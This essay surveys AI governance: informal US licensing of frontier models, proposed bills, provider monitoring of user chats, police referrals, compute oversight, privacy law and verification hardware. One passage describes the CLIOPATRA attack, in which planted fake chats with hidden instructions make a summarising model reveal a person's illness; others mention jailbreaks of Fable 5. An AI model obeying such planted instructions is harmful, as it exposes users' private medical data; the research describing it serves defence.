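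The secrecy leaves basic questions unanswered. In *The Many Open Questions*, a Lawfare article published in October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether participating developers may still share their models with other governments.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner had made his full argument earlier, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step created a licence, he argues, but together the steps have the same effect. The government sets the standard, decides who receives a model early and influences when everyone else can have it. After what happened to Anthropic, developers know what might follow if they refuse a polite request. Conner's think tank opposes the administration on many issues, but a supporter of rapid AI development reached much the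 same conclusion in June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026).

One objection to calling this licensing is that a licence normally makes it illegal to release a product without permission, and no rule does that here. Just Security pointed out when the order appeared that the president could not lawfully create a compulsory permit without a statute, and that courts would quickly block an attempt. The case for calling it licensing also depends mainly on two events, the order against Anthropic and the request to OpenAI. "Licensing in practice" fairly describes how the government treated the most capable American models that summer, but it is harder to judge whether the description is still accurate while the framework is secret.

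The government can also make participation compulsory more quietly, by buying only from companies that take part. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, a security review for cloud services, which began as guidance to federal agencies, became a practical requirement for selling to them, and later entered the law. An agency could similarly give bidders extra credit for having their models tested, and later make testing a minimum condition. Contractors would pass the condition on to their suppliers, so it could reach a developer that had never signed a government contract.

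### A licence in law and a licence by pressure

Informal pressure can work faster than legislation. The government acted three days after Fable 5's release, whereas Congress has taken years to agree on far smaller matters. Officials can also revise a classified benchmark whenever models improve. Conner himself accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

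But a developer under informal pressure does not know what standard it has to meet and has no clear way to appeal. The June order states that it gives nobody a right they can enforce in court. A company could challenge an unfair contract decision, but Tillipman notes that the court might never see the classified benchmark behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* adds that the government's poor relationship with Anthropic made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt a company they disliked. A published test applied to every developer would make officials' motives easier to check.

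Conner describes two ways officials could abuse such a system. Before an election, they might name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner but not the Democratic National Committee. Or a president might hold back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family had invested. Conner gives no evidence that either has happened, but argues that the public might never find out if it did.

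A legislated licence could keep much of the speed. Conner suggests that Congress let the president restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses the restriction and the courts can review it. Congress might also be able to overrule it. Tillipman would make CAISI responsible for the public standard, let accredited outside firms do much of the testing, and have the NSA supply classified details about threats. She would keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train their models to pass.

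Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. The government might still block one of Anthropic's own releases under such a process, but the company would know what it had to prove.

The 2023 white paper's warnings about rigid rules and dependent regulators apply to a statute at least as much as to an informal request. An American licence for weights would also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licence in case they do.

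### Two proposals for Congress

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to a November article in Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. This goes further than requiring a licence to train, because developers could not apply for a permit for the banned systems. In November, Casar made a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, his priority for the next Congress.

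Enforcing the Sanders-Casar bill would require much more monitoring than any current law does. Officials would have to find large training runs and test unfinished models for the listed traits, which may appear only after weeks of training. Methods for checking a run without the developer's cooperation are not ready. Developers beyond the reach of American law would not be bound unless other countries passed similar laws.

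The other proposal is a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately in Congress until Politico published it on 16 October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and firms that evaluated models would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic called the wording on state laws "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

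Under that draft, the June order against Fable 5 would probably have failed if Anthropic's account of the evidence is right. A jailbreak that exposed flaws other models could also find would persuade few judges that a catastrophe was imminent. The imminence requirement could also block an order against a more dangerous model, because tests usually measure what a model can do, and a court might not call the danger imminent without evidence that someone was about to misuse the model.

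## Monitoring what people do with AI models

A developer can obey every training rule, pass the government's tests and still have customers who use its model for crime. The same general-purpose model can write a nurse's cover letter and a fraudster's emails, so a check before release cannot separate the two uses. Companies that host models therefore monitor what users ask for.

Rules about training also miss abilities that a model gains later, such as when people connect it to tools and memory so it works as an agent, or let it attempt a problem many times. In an example from Ansari's *Beyond Training*, a capability might take 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass, but only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. A regulator who counted only training compute would overlook the second model, but its provider could at least notice the heavy use.

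### From an automated flag to a ban

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the usual sequence. Software first scans conversations for signs of trouble. It uses classifiers, which are AI models that sort text into categories, and hash matching, which recognises copies of known files. When the software flags a conversation, trained staff read it together with the surrounding messages and the account's earlier activity. They may dismiss the flag, ban the user, or send the case to investigators, who refer a small number of cases to the police. Banned users can appeal.

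Classifiers can also intercept a request before the model answers. Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, came with classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, in which a competitor collects a model's answers in bulk to train its own. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user receives a notice. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happened in less than 5% of sessions. The company admitted that the classifiers flagged some harmless requests. It also chose to divert most biology and chemistry questions to Opus 4.8, because it was no longer certain that blocking a narrow set of weapons questions was enough.

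Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a brief test. These tests did not rule out lesser jailbreaks, such as the one Amazon researchers reportedly found before the government suspended the model.

Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* drew attention to a less noticeable safeguard, which limited the use of Fable 5 to develop frontier AI models. Anthropic had disclosed it in a long technical document. Jeremy Howard objected that hidden limits slowed science because researchers could not tell how the system was behaving. According to *AI safety controls become transparent*, Anthropic apologised and began showing users when it switched them to a weaker model. A visible notice helps attackers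 learn which wording triggers the filter, but without one, researchers may not know that a weaker model has answered and may draw the wrong conclusion from the result.

Investigators can detect some misuse only by comparing accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) described a group of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a website with copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favoured Russia. OpenAI banned the accounts. The campaign seems to have reached few people.

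Bans are far more common than these cases might suggest. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026). The total is a poor measure of danger, because it includes people who broke the terms of service or used Claude from an unsupported country, and one operator can open many accounts. Users filed 398,000 appeals in the same period, and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one for every nine or ten appeals. The error rate for all bans could be higher or lower, because spammers may seldom appeal and some people banned by mistake will have gone to another company instead.

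Automated detection works best when it can compare content with a list of known examples. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in those six months, 12,614 came from matching files against known abuse images. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 such reports for the same period. No similar list exists for threats of violence, so reviewers have to judge what a person means.

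### Studying use without reading the chats

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its models without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. An AI model notes the main features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar conversations and discards any group that comes from too few accounts.
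3. A model writes a title and a short summary for each remaining group.
4. Another model reads the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private information.

Analysts using Clio see only its summaries. In a test on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace the results back to individual accounts. It has to do so because investigators cannot identify an offender if the system hides individuals. In one search, Clio found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke the rules on its own, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them.

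Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's classifiers. They had flagged people who wanted help with their CVs, programmers with security questions, and players discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. But they flagged only 31% of a group of conversations involving unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse, because it looks for patterns across many conversations.

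Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In a pilot that Anthropic presented in August 2026, Stanford, Oxford and the research group METR used it for their own studies. Each received results from about 250,000 conversations, and Anthropic staff checked every group of results by hand before sharing it. The pilot excluded business customers.

Opening the system to outsiders makes its privacy protections more important, and *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that gets past them. The hypothetical attacker knows a person's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn their illness. The attacker plants fake chats that resemble the target's, so that the system groups them together. The number of fakes is one below the minimum group size, so the system keeps the group only if the target's chat joins it. Hidden instructions in the fake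 chats then make the summarising model reveal the illness. The attack recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and its high-confidence answers were almost always right.

Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio containing artificial medical chats. On the live service, an attacker might have to plant millions of conversations to be sure that some were sampled. Anthropic's auditors could not identify any users in the pilot, but the researchers object that the audit did not consider an outsider who planted chats.

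*Urania* (2025) offers an alternative based on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can affect the published result. This suits research on how people use AI, but it would not help find a particular dangerous user, because it is designed to conceal individual conversations.

### When a company should call the police

OpenAI makes a referral to law enforcement when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". It made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so this is at most about one referral per million users. It gave no earlier figure for comparison and did not disclose how many led to arrests or charges.

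In 2025, OpenAI decided not to report a user to the authorities who later killed eight people. Its software had flagged her account that June, and reviewers banned it for using the model "in furtherance of violent activities", according to BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy*. Fortune (2026) reports that about a dozen employees debated whether to alert the authorities but concluded that the activity did not meet the company's criteria. On 10 February 2026, the 18-year-old killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. She then killed five children and a teacher at a school, and took her own life, according to the broadcaster DW.

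Once her name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had got around the ban with a second ChatGPT account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, disclosed this in a letter to Canada's AI minister. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had already made its criteria more flexible, so that a user need not mention a target, a method and a time to meet them, and that it would now refer the account it banned in 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in April.

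Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. The police would have received it eight months earlier, and OpenAI's reviewers had seen no imminent plan in the conversations. But a company sees only what someone types, and the police may already know that the person owns guns or has threatened a neighbour. This is a good reason for companies to refer some cases to the police even when they find the evidence inconclusive.

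The argument for a high threshold for alerting the police is that people also write about violence when they are working on a novel, angry or distressed. Since real plotters are very rare, a lower threshold would send the police mostly to people who were never going to hurt anyone. Some people who needed help might also stop confiding in a chatbot, or switch to one that nobody monitors.

Even a referral that leads to an arrest can be hard to assess. Rijo describes a Brazilian farmer who allegedly spent two months telling ChatGPT about plans to murder his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI alerted the FBI, which informed Brazil's justice ministry. The farmer spent 54 days in custody and was then released with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies that he is guilty and says investigators received only his messages, not ChatGPT's replies.

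Anthropic also reports users. *'You are never truly anonymous'* (Constantin, October 2026) describes how deputies arrested a Florida woman after the company reported a chat in which she allegedly threatened to "shoot up" a sheriff's office. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, this one and another over an alleged threat against Anthropic's chief executive, and objects that the company has published no threshold for either.

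David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, wants a national threshold for such reports. A law would set the same rule for users of every chatbot, and elected politicians would be accountable for it. It would need careful drafting, because a company that faced a penalty for failing to report but none for a false alarm would have a strong incentive to report too much.

OpenAI has meanwhile added a response short of calling the police. ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and the company may temporarily pause the account after several such chats, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). OpenAI also plans to report on its safeguards every six months from early 2027, but it has not committed to publishing the number of referrals by country or the number of chats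 it ends.

### Identity checks and vetted access

A provider can also restrict who can use a dangerous capability. By April 2026, Anthropic was introducing identity checks "for a few use cases", according to its help page, as copied in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026). Some users must verify their identity before they can use certain capabilities. Ansari notes that Anthropic may collect information including identity documents and biometric data in defined circumstances.

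Anthropic selects who can use its most capable models. In June 2026 it gave members of Project Glasswing access to the less restricted Mythos 5, and said it would add more partners in consultation with the US government. It also planned to let a small number of researchers at life-science organisations use Fable 5 without the biology and chemistry filters, but with the cyber filters still on. Anthropic invited cybersecurity organisations to apply in future, but its announcement mentioned no route for a volunteer who maintains software alone. That volunteer would have to use Fable 5 with its filters and accept the weaker model's answers.

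Vetted users still need monitoring, as one of Anthropic's failures illustrates. From May 2025 to April 2026, its biological-weapons classifiers did not run on the platforms where contract workers rated and tested its models. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off logging. About 50,000 people generated some 133 million exchanges in that time, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Outside vendors had vetted the workers, but many vendors could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

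Anthropic later had a model search the raw transcripts, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from the company's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They could do this only because the transcripts still existed, which is the main safety argument for keeping records.

Anthropic now keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and similarly capable models for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It says it will use the data only for safety, log every time an employee looks at it, and delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Ansari found that OpenAI also keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default but lets approved customers opt out. Google's standard period is 90 days.

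Governments can ask for whatever a company keeps. Their requests to OpenAI for the content of users' conversations or other material rose from 75 in the second half of 2025 to 146 in the first half of 2026, and emergency requests rose from 10 to 28.

### Which measures are ready, and what they miss

Ansari's September 2026 taxonomy covers 20 ways of governing AI at the point of use. He based his ratings of them mainly on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

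| Readiness | Observing use | Checking that the records are true | Intervening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now | Count the computing behind each request; record the region that served it; identify the account | Sign records of an agent's actions; report capability tests; log an answer's sources; read the model's written reasoning | Control access; filter answers; restrict regions; limit the rate of requests; restrict agents' actions and tools; switch a deployment off |
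| 2 to 3 years | Infer the type of work from which parts of the model are active | Use secure hardware to confirm which model gave an answer | |
| 5 to 10 years | | Prove an answer's origin cryptographically; attach a hardware certificate to it | |
| Speculative | Measure the energy each request uses | | |

Fifteen of the 20 methods are available now, including all seven ways of intervening. Ansari counts a method as available if a major provider already uses the underlying technology, whether or not it would satisfy a regulator. Most of the methods that would let an outsider confirm what a provider says about itself are less mature.

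He also tested each measure against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the company that deploys the model, the user, and someone who retrains or builds on it. Filtering answers was adequate against two of the 12, partly effective against five and inadequate against five. No measure was adequate against a state that deployed the model itself.

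The companies cannot review chats or suspend accounts when someone runs a model on their own machine. Someone with enough skill and hardware can therefore avoid monitoring by accepting a somewhat less capable model, although a website that hosts such a model for other people can still impose its own checks. Monitoring by providers will be better at catching impulsive or careless people, like those in the police cases, who typed their threats into ordinary accounts.

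## Privacy and civil liberties: what monitoring collects and how it can be limited

A company that hosts an AI model can read what its customers type, including medical worries and family quarrels, while an inspector who checks a chip's serial number learns almost nothing about anyone. People who object to "monitoring" in general tend not to distinguish between these two kinds.

| Form of monitoring | Data | About whom | Who holds the data |
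|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Serial numbers, locations, owners and sometimes current users | Mostly companies with data centres | Chip sellers, or whoever runs a registry |
| Training runs | Hashes of the weights, plus training data, settings and checkpoints for any run that inspectors check | Developers, and people whose details are in the training data | Developers keep the originals; inspectors keep the hashes and results |
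| Cloud customers | Identity, ownership, key staff, stated purpose, chip-hours and patterns of use | Firms that rent a lot of compute | Cloud providers; governments receive some reports |
| Developers | Test results, safety plans, security arrangements and incident reports | A few companies and their staff | Developers, regulators and auditors; the public sees part |
| Users | Questions, answers, account details and sometimes identity documents | Anyone who uses a hosted model | The company that hosts the model; the police receive some cases |

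*Beyond Training* points out that monitoring each request affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring a training run. The law on monitoring requests is also less developed than the technology. Company records can be sensitive too. Sastry and colleagues warn that leaked compute figures could show a competitor or a rival government how much it would cost to copy a model, and that a central store of such records would attract thieves.

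### More ambitious aims need more intrusive monitoring

A reporting rule can be narrow enough not to affect most people. President Biden's 2023 order covered training runs above 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting that much compute would cost at least $100 million, far more than any individual, university laboratory or start-up could afford. They also estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of advanced chips produced in 2022, and fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

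Governments would need inspectors as well as reports to enforce a limit on training. Baker and colleagues confine their proposals to work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so the checks would mainly affect data-centre operators, developers and their staff. Even so, they warn that verification could expose sensitive information and hinder innovation. Better lie detectors might make staff interviews more useful, but governments could also abuse the detectors.

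A complete halt would affect many more people. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers fear that superintelligence would cause human extinction, has drafted a treaty that shows what a halt might involve. The treaty, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At full speed, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

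The treaty would also ban research that makes small computers dangerous. Better algorithms have been reducing the compute needed for a given capability about threefold a year. At that rate, the limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to a single chip within two and a half years to give the same protection, and home computers would eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers, and consider it "certainly not morally desirable to do so". Governments would instead monitor the people able to do the banned research, perhaps tens of thousands worldwide, through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This would keep the public's computers private but take away some of those scientists' freedom.

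In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, MIRI researchers Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list measures that various plans for a halt might use. These include tracking where key researchers are and whom they work for, monitoring their computers, and restricting sales of personal computers and gaming chips. Some consumer hardware might have to include monitoring, though the three hope to exempt consumer machines unless advanced models have already spread or dangerous work has come to need very little compute.

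They also rate how ready each measure is. Governments could track researchers, inspect data centres and spy on AI projects without new technology, but nobody has a working prototype of an automated auditor, an AI system that would look for forbidden work and keep everything else private. On-chip mechanisms are at the same early stage. A government that had to act quickly would therefore depend heavily on watching people.

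Some ways of halting AI development would require less monitoring. One plan in the paper is to stop the production of AI chips, which are made in a few dozen large and fragile factories. Rival governments could use satellite images and electricity use to check that the factories had closed. But the plan would work only if production stopped before the world had enough chips to build dangerous AI. Barnett and colleagues argue that governments will need much more invasive measures if they wait until dangerous AI is in use, so targeted oversight now could mean less intrusion later. This argument is persuasive only to people who already expect AI to become dangerous.

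Shavit would limit monitoring to data centres. He considers policing citizens' use of their own computers "highly unacceptable on ethical grounds", even though he accepts that people can do substantial harm with small models, for instance by building drones for terrorism. Governments can easily keep to this principle while the most dangerous models need thousands of specialised chips. If those models no longer needed such chips, governments would have to abandon either the principle or the attempt to control the models through hardware.

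### How a monitoring system acquires new uses

Function creep is the spread of a system to purposes other than the one that first justified it. Bank reporting is a useful precedent because the know-your-customer proposals for cloud computing borrow from it. Under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later laws, American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 and any transactions that look suspicious. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

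According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), institutions filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports that year and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. Staff at 464 agencies could search the database, and officials ran more than 63.9 million searches.

Monitoring bank transactions is also expensive. The Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* surveyed 19 banks that together spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on compliance. In 2017 they reviewed some 16 million alerts and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the banks that kept count, a median of 4% of these reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held at all 19, about one alert in 600 led to an inquiry. Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report* cites another survey by the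 institute, which found that each report took a bank 21.41 hours, compared with FinCEN's estimate of 1.98.

The institute represents banks, which would like lighter rules, and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank that filed it. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), surveyed six federal law enforcement agencies and found that more than 72% of their personnel had used the reports in investigations between 2015 and 2018 (*Anti-Money Laundering*, 2020). According to FinCEN, the main subject appeared in at least one bank filing in 88.6% of the criminal cases that tax investigators opened in fiscal 2025, but only 11.7% of investigations began with a filing. The database seems more useful for learning about known suspects than for finding new ones. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track how useful the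 reports are, so the database's overall value is hard to judge.

Officials can extend the system without a new law, because the reporting duty covers possible violations of any law or regulation. In a November 2025 alert, FinCEN (2025) told money-transfer businesses that the duty applied when people without legal immigration status sent abroad money earned from unlawful work. The threshold was only $2,000. Orrick's *FinCEN issues alert on cross-border fund transfers for suspicious activity reports* (2025) connects the alert to an executive order on immigration. Analysts quoted in *FinCEN Targets Undocumented Migrants in Latest Advisory* said the alert appeared to contradict earlier guidance and could expose migrants to detention or deportation.

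Monitoring can also flag people for their political opinions. The Republican-controlled House Judiciary Committee (2025) described a document that federal officials had shared with financial institutions. The document showed how to filter payments for words such as "MAGA" and "TRUMP", and treated purchases of books with extremist views, including religious texts, as possible evidence of violent extremism. The committee's majority had a political interest in the matter, and the document does not prove that banks used the filters. But a future government of either party could send similar suggestions to cloud providers or AI companies.

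Monitoring can also expand because nobody updates its thresholds. US officials set the $10,000 threshold for cash reports in the early 1970s and had not changed it by 2025, so inflation brought much smaller sums, in real terms, under the rule. Doubling it would have eliminated 65% of the cash reports in 2018, according to an analysis that GAO cites. A fixed compute threshold could likewise come to cover a large part of the AI industry.

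The Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device, failed before officials had much chance to find new uses for it. The government planned to split each chip's secret key between two agencies, which would combine the halves when investigators had legal authority to listen to a call. With every call, the chip sent a block of data that investigators needed to identify the key. A 16-bit checksum was supposed to stop users from forging this block, but one random forgery in 65,536 would pass. Matt Blaze, the AT&T researcher who found the flaw, showed that a user could keep trying forgeries until one passed, then make calls that the government could not decrypt. Criminals with some technical skill could have escaped surveillance, while the government would still have held keys to honest customers' phones. A flawed monitoring feature in AI chips could likewise let skilled violators escape while leaving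 honest users exposed to monitoring.

The risk of function creep depends on what the records contain. A bank report names a person and describes something that person did, so it is useful in many kinds of investigation, as are cloud customer records and stored chats. A hash of model weights is of little use except for checking a training run.

### Legal limits in the United States and Europe

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, but it gives weak protection to records that a business holds about its customers. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled that bank customers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank's records. The government could probably rely on this ruling to make cloud providers report who rents large amounts of compute.

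Monitoring chats raises harder privacy questions. *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) held that police generally need a warrant to get a long history of a phone's location from the phone company, because that history reveals so much about the owner's life. Someone's conversations with a chatbot may reveal more, but *Carpenter* concerned location data, and the court called its decision narrow.

The Fourth Amendment restrains the government, so a company that scans chats on its own initiative does not need a warrant. If a law compelled the company to scan everyone's chats, a court might treat it as an agent of the government. US law on child sexual abuse images avoids this problem by requiring companies to report the images they find, but not to look for them.

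Officials usually need a warrant to inspect a business, or a procedure that lets the owner object first. "Closely regulated" industries are an exception, but in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court said it had recognised only four of them (alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards) and declined to add hotels. Surprise inspections of data centres without a warrant might therefore not survive a legal challenge. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting inspectors' discretion and giving owners a quick way to object.

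The First Amendment matters most for rules about publication. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that it covers source code, although the government may regulate what code does with a good enough reason. Courts have not settled whether it covers model weights, which people cannot read. A research paper is plainly speech, so the research ban in MIRI's treaty would face a stronger objection. Scher and colleagues point out that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research, but that precedent is not very secure. In 1979 a judge blocked a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb, and the government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere.

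Reporting requirements can raise free-speech problems too. In 2024 an appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. A requirement to report the size of a training run is easier to defend because companies would be disclosing a fact rather than an opinion on a controversial subject.

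European law limits the reuse of data more directly. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation needs a legal basis to handle personal data, may collect only what it needs, and may not reuse the data for an incompatible purpose. The last rule targets function creep, though governments can legislate exceptions for crime and security. Because the GDPR protects only data about living people, it would usually not cover a chip's serial number or a company's compute total, but it would cover chats, the names of a customer's directors, and much training data. Ansari notes that rules on transferring personal data between the EU and the United States would complicate reporting by cloud providers.

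The EU's highest court has also rejected indiscriminate record-keeping. In 2014 it struck down a law that made phone and internet companies keep data on practically everyone's communications for six months to two years, including those of people with no connection to serious crime. A duty to store every chatbot conversation would invite the same objection, but a register of firms that rent thousands of AI chips would be much easier to justify.

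### Checking a claim without seeing the data

Inspectors can sometimes check something without seeing it. Researchers in nuclear arms control have developed "information barriers", which let an inspector confirm a fact about a warhead without learning its design. Sastry and colleagues hope that similar technology could give an AI regulator as little as one bit of information, showing whether a computation complied with the rules.

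| Method | What it could prove | Main cost | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure hardware | That a chip ran a particular program or safety test | Trust in the chip's maker; some flaws require new chips | In commercial use, but not ready to check a frontier training run |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a calculation on hidden data gave the stated result | Much more computation than the original calculation | Too slow for frontier training |
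| On-chip guarantees | How much a chip computed and on what data, and that it did not do certain things | New tamper-proof hardware, and perhaps slower chips | Several years of development |
| Aggregate reports | Very little by themselves, since they state totals that someone has to trust | Cheap, but individual cases stay hidden | Available now |

A secure chip has a secret key built in at the factory. When it starts, it checks that its software carries a valid signature. It then runs a program in a protected area that even the chip's owner should not be able to read, and signs a statement of what it ran. A regulator can check the signature without seeing the data. Nvidia's H100 already has such features, which protect cloud customers who share machines. Ansari considers them suitable for limited checks on single chips, but not yet for a training run that uses thousands of them. He warns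 that an attacker may be able to infer secrets by measuring a chip's power use.

On-chip guarantees would go further. In a design called FlexHEG, a second processor sits beside the AI chip in a sealed case and monitors every instruction and all the data going in and out. It can then certify, for example, that the chip stayed below a compute limit. If someone opens the case, the processor erases its secrets and can permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible but expect early versions to compromise on security. Ansari found no published answer to how much the monitoring would slow the chip down. The processor could also become a spying device if someone changed its rules, so the designers recommend open-source components, which outsiders can examine.

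A zero-knowledge proof protects the developer's secrets with mathematics instead of a sealed case. The developer first commits to its data and weights, for example by publishing a hash of them. It then expresses the calculation as a set of equations and produces a proof that the hidden numbers satisfy them. The regulator can check the proof without seeing those numbers. But the developer has to account for every step of the calculation, and a frontier training run has more than 10^25 steps. Ansari's 2026 review repeats Shavit's 2023 judgement that this is too slow.

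With aggregate reporting, a much simpler option, a cloud provider could tell a regulator how many customers had passed a compute threshold without naming them. The provider could also estimate how many were training AI models. In one set of tests that Ansari cites, software identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. These totals would help the regulator decide whether a problem exists, but not which customers to investigate. In a country where only one company could afford a training run above the threshold, a total of one would also reveal that company's identity.

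### Whether privacy and verification must conflict

Better engineering could remove most of the conflict between privacy and verification when a regulator has a narrow question about a training run the developer has declared. A zero-knowledge proof can make the regulator almost certain that a claim is true and reveal nothing else, but it takes too much computation to use on large training runs. Ansari writes that "perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension", and that better engineering alone cannot resolve the political objections to hardware controls. This is a fair description of the methods available now, but it is too strong as a general principle.

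Such a proof would help less with undeclared runs, because a proof about one data centre gives no information about a second one that the developer has hidden. To look for hidden sites, inspectors have to trace chips, visit buildings and talk to staff, and they will learn unrelated things as they do. A proof also covers only the question it was designed for, so it could miss a danger that an experienced person would notice by looking around. If the purpose is to catch an individual, the investigator eventually has to know who it is, as Anthropic found with Clio.

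An inspector who could ask any yes-or-no question might gradually work out a developer's secret settings, because twenty answers are enough to distinguish between more than a million possibilities. An agreement could prevent this by specifying the questions in advance, but a developer that intended to cheat would then know what to prepare for.

### The safeguards that Sastry and colleagues propose

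Sastry and colleagues support compute governance but think it could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments. They recommend five safeguards:

- Exclude small-scale AI computing, and computing that has nothing to do with AI. In practice, this means high thresholds and no monitoring of consumer devices.
- Collect as little information as possible, restrict who can see it, and use privacy-preserving technology where it works.
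- Reserve controls on compute for harms so large that nobody could compensate the victims afterwards. For lesser harms, fines and lawsuits are usually better.
- Review the thresholds, the list of controlled technologies and the methods of detection at least once a year.
- Write limits into law where possible. A statute could specify what regulators may ask for and from whom, and provide for court review, internal inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

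The first safeguard protects ordinary people the most, but it may not last. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone might eventually train a dangerous model on many linked gaming chips. If that becomes possible, they would have governments rely more on tools other than compute governance, whereas MIRI's researchers would restrict the research beforehand.

A yearly review would help keep a threshold from going unchanged for half a century, as the $10,000 bank threshold did. American rules on dangerous pathogens already require officials to review the list of controlled organisms at least every two years. But a review can tighten a rule as easily as relax it, and the officials conducting it may be reluctant to give up information they are used to having. A legislature could guard against this by making the monitoring power expire unless legislators vote to renew it.

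These safeguards were designed for chips and data centres, so they offer little protection to someone talking to a chatbot. The nearest equivalents for chats are limits on how long a company keeps them and who may open them, such as Anthropic's 30-day retention period and its log of employees' access. In the United States, companies mostly set these limits themselves and can change them.

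## Whether monitoring concentrates power

A monitoring system could protect everyone's privacy and still leave a few companies or officials in control of the most capable models. Jeremy Howard objected to the 2023 white paper on frontier AI mainly because he feared that rules meant to keep AI safe would make a small group so powerful that society might not survive.

### Howard's argument in five steps

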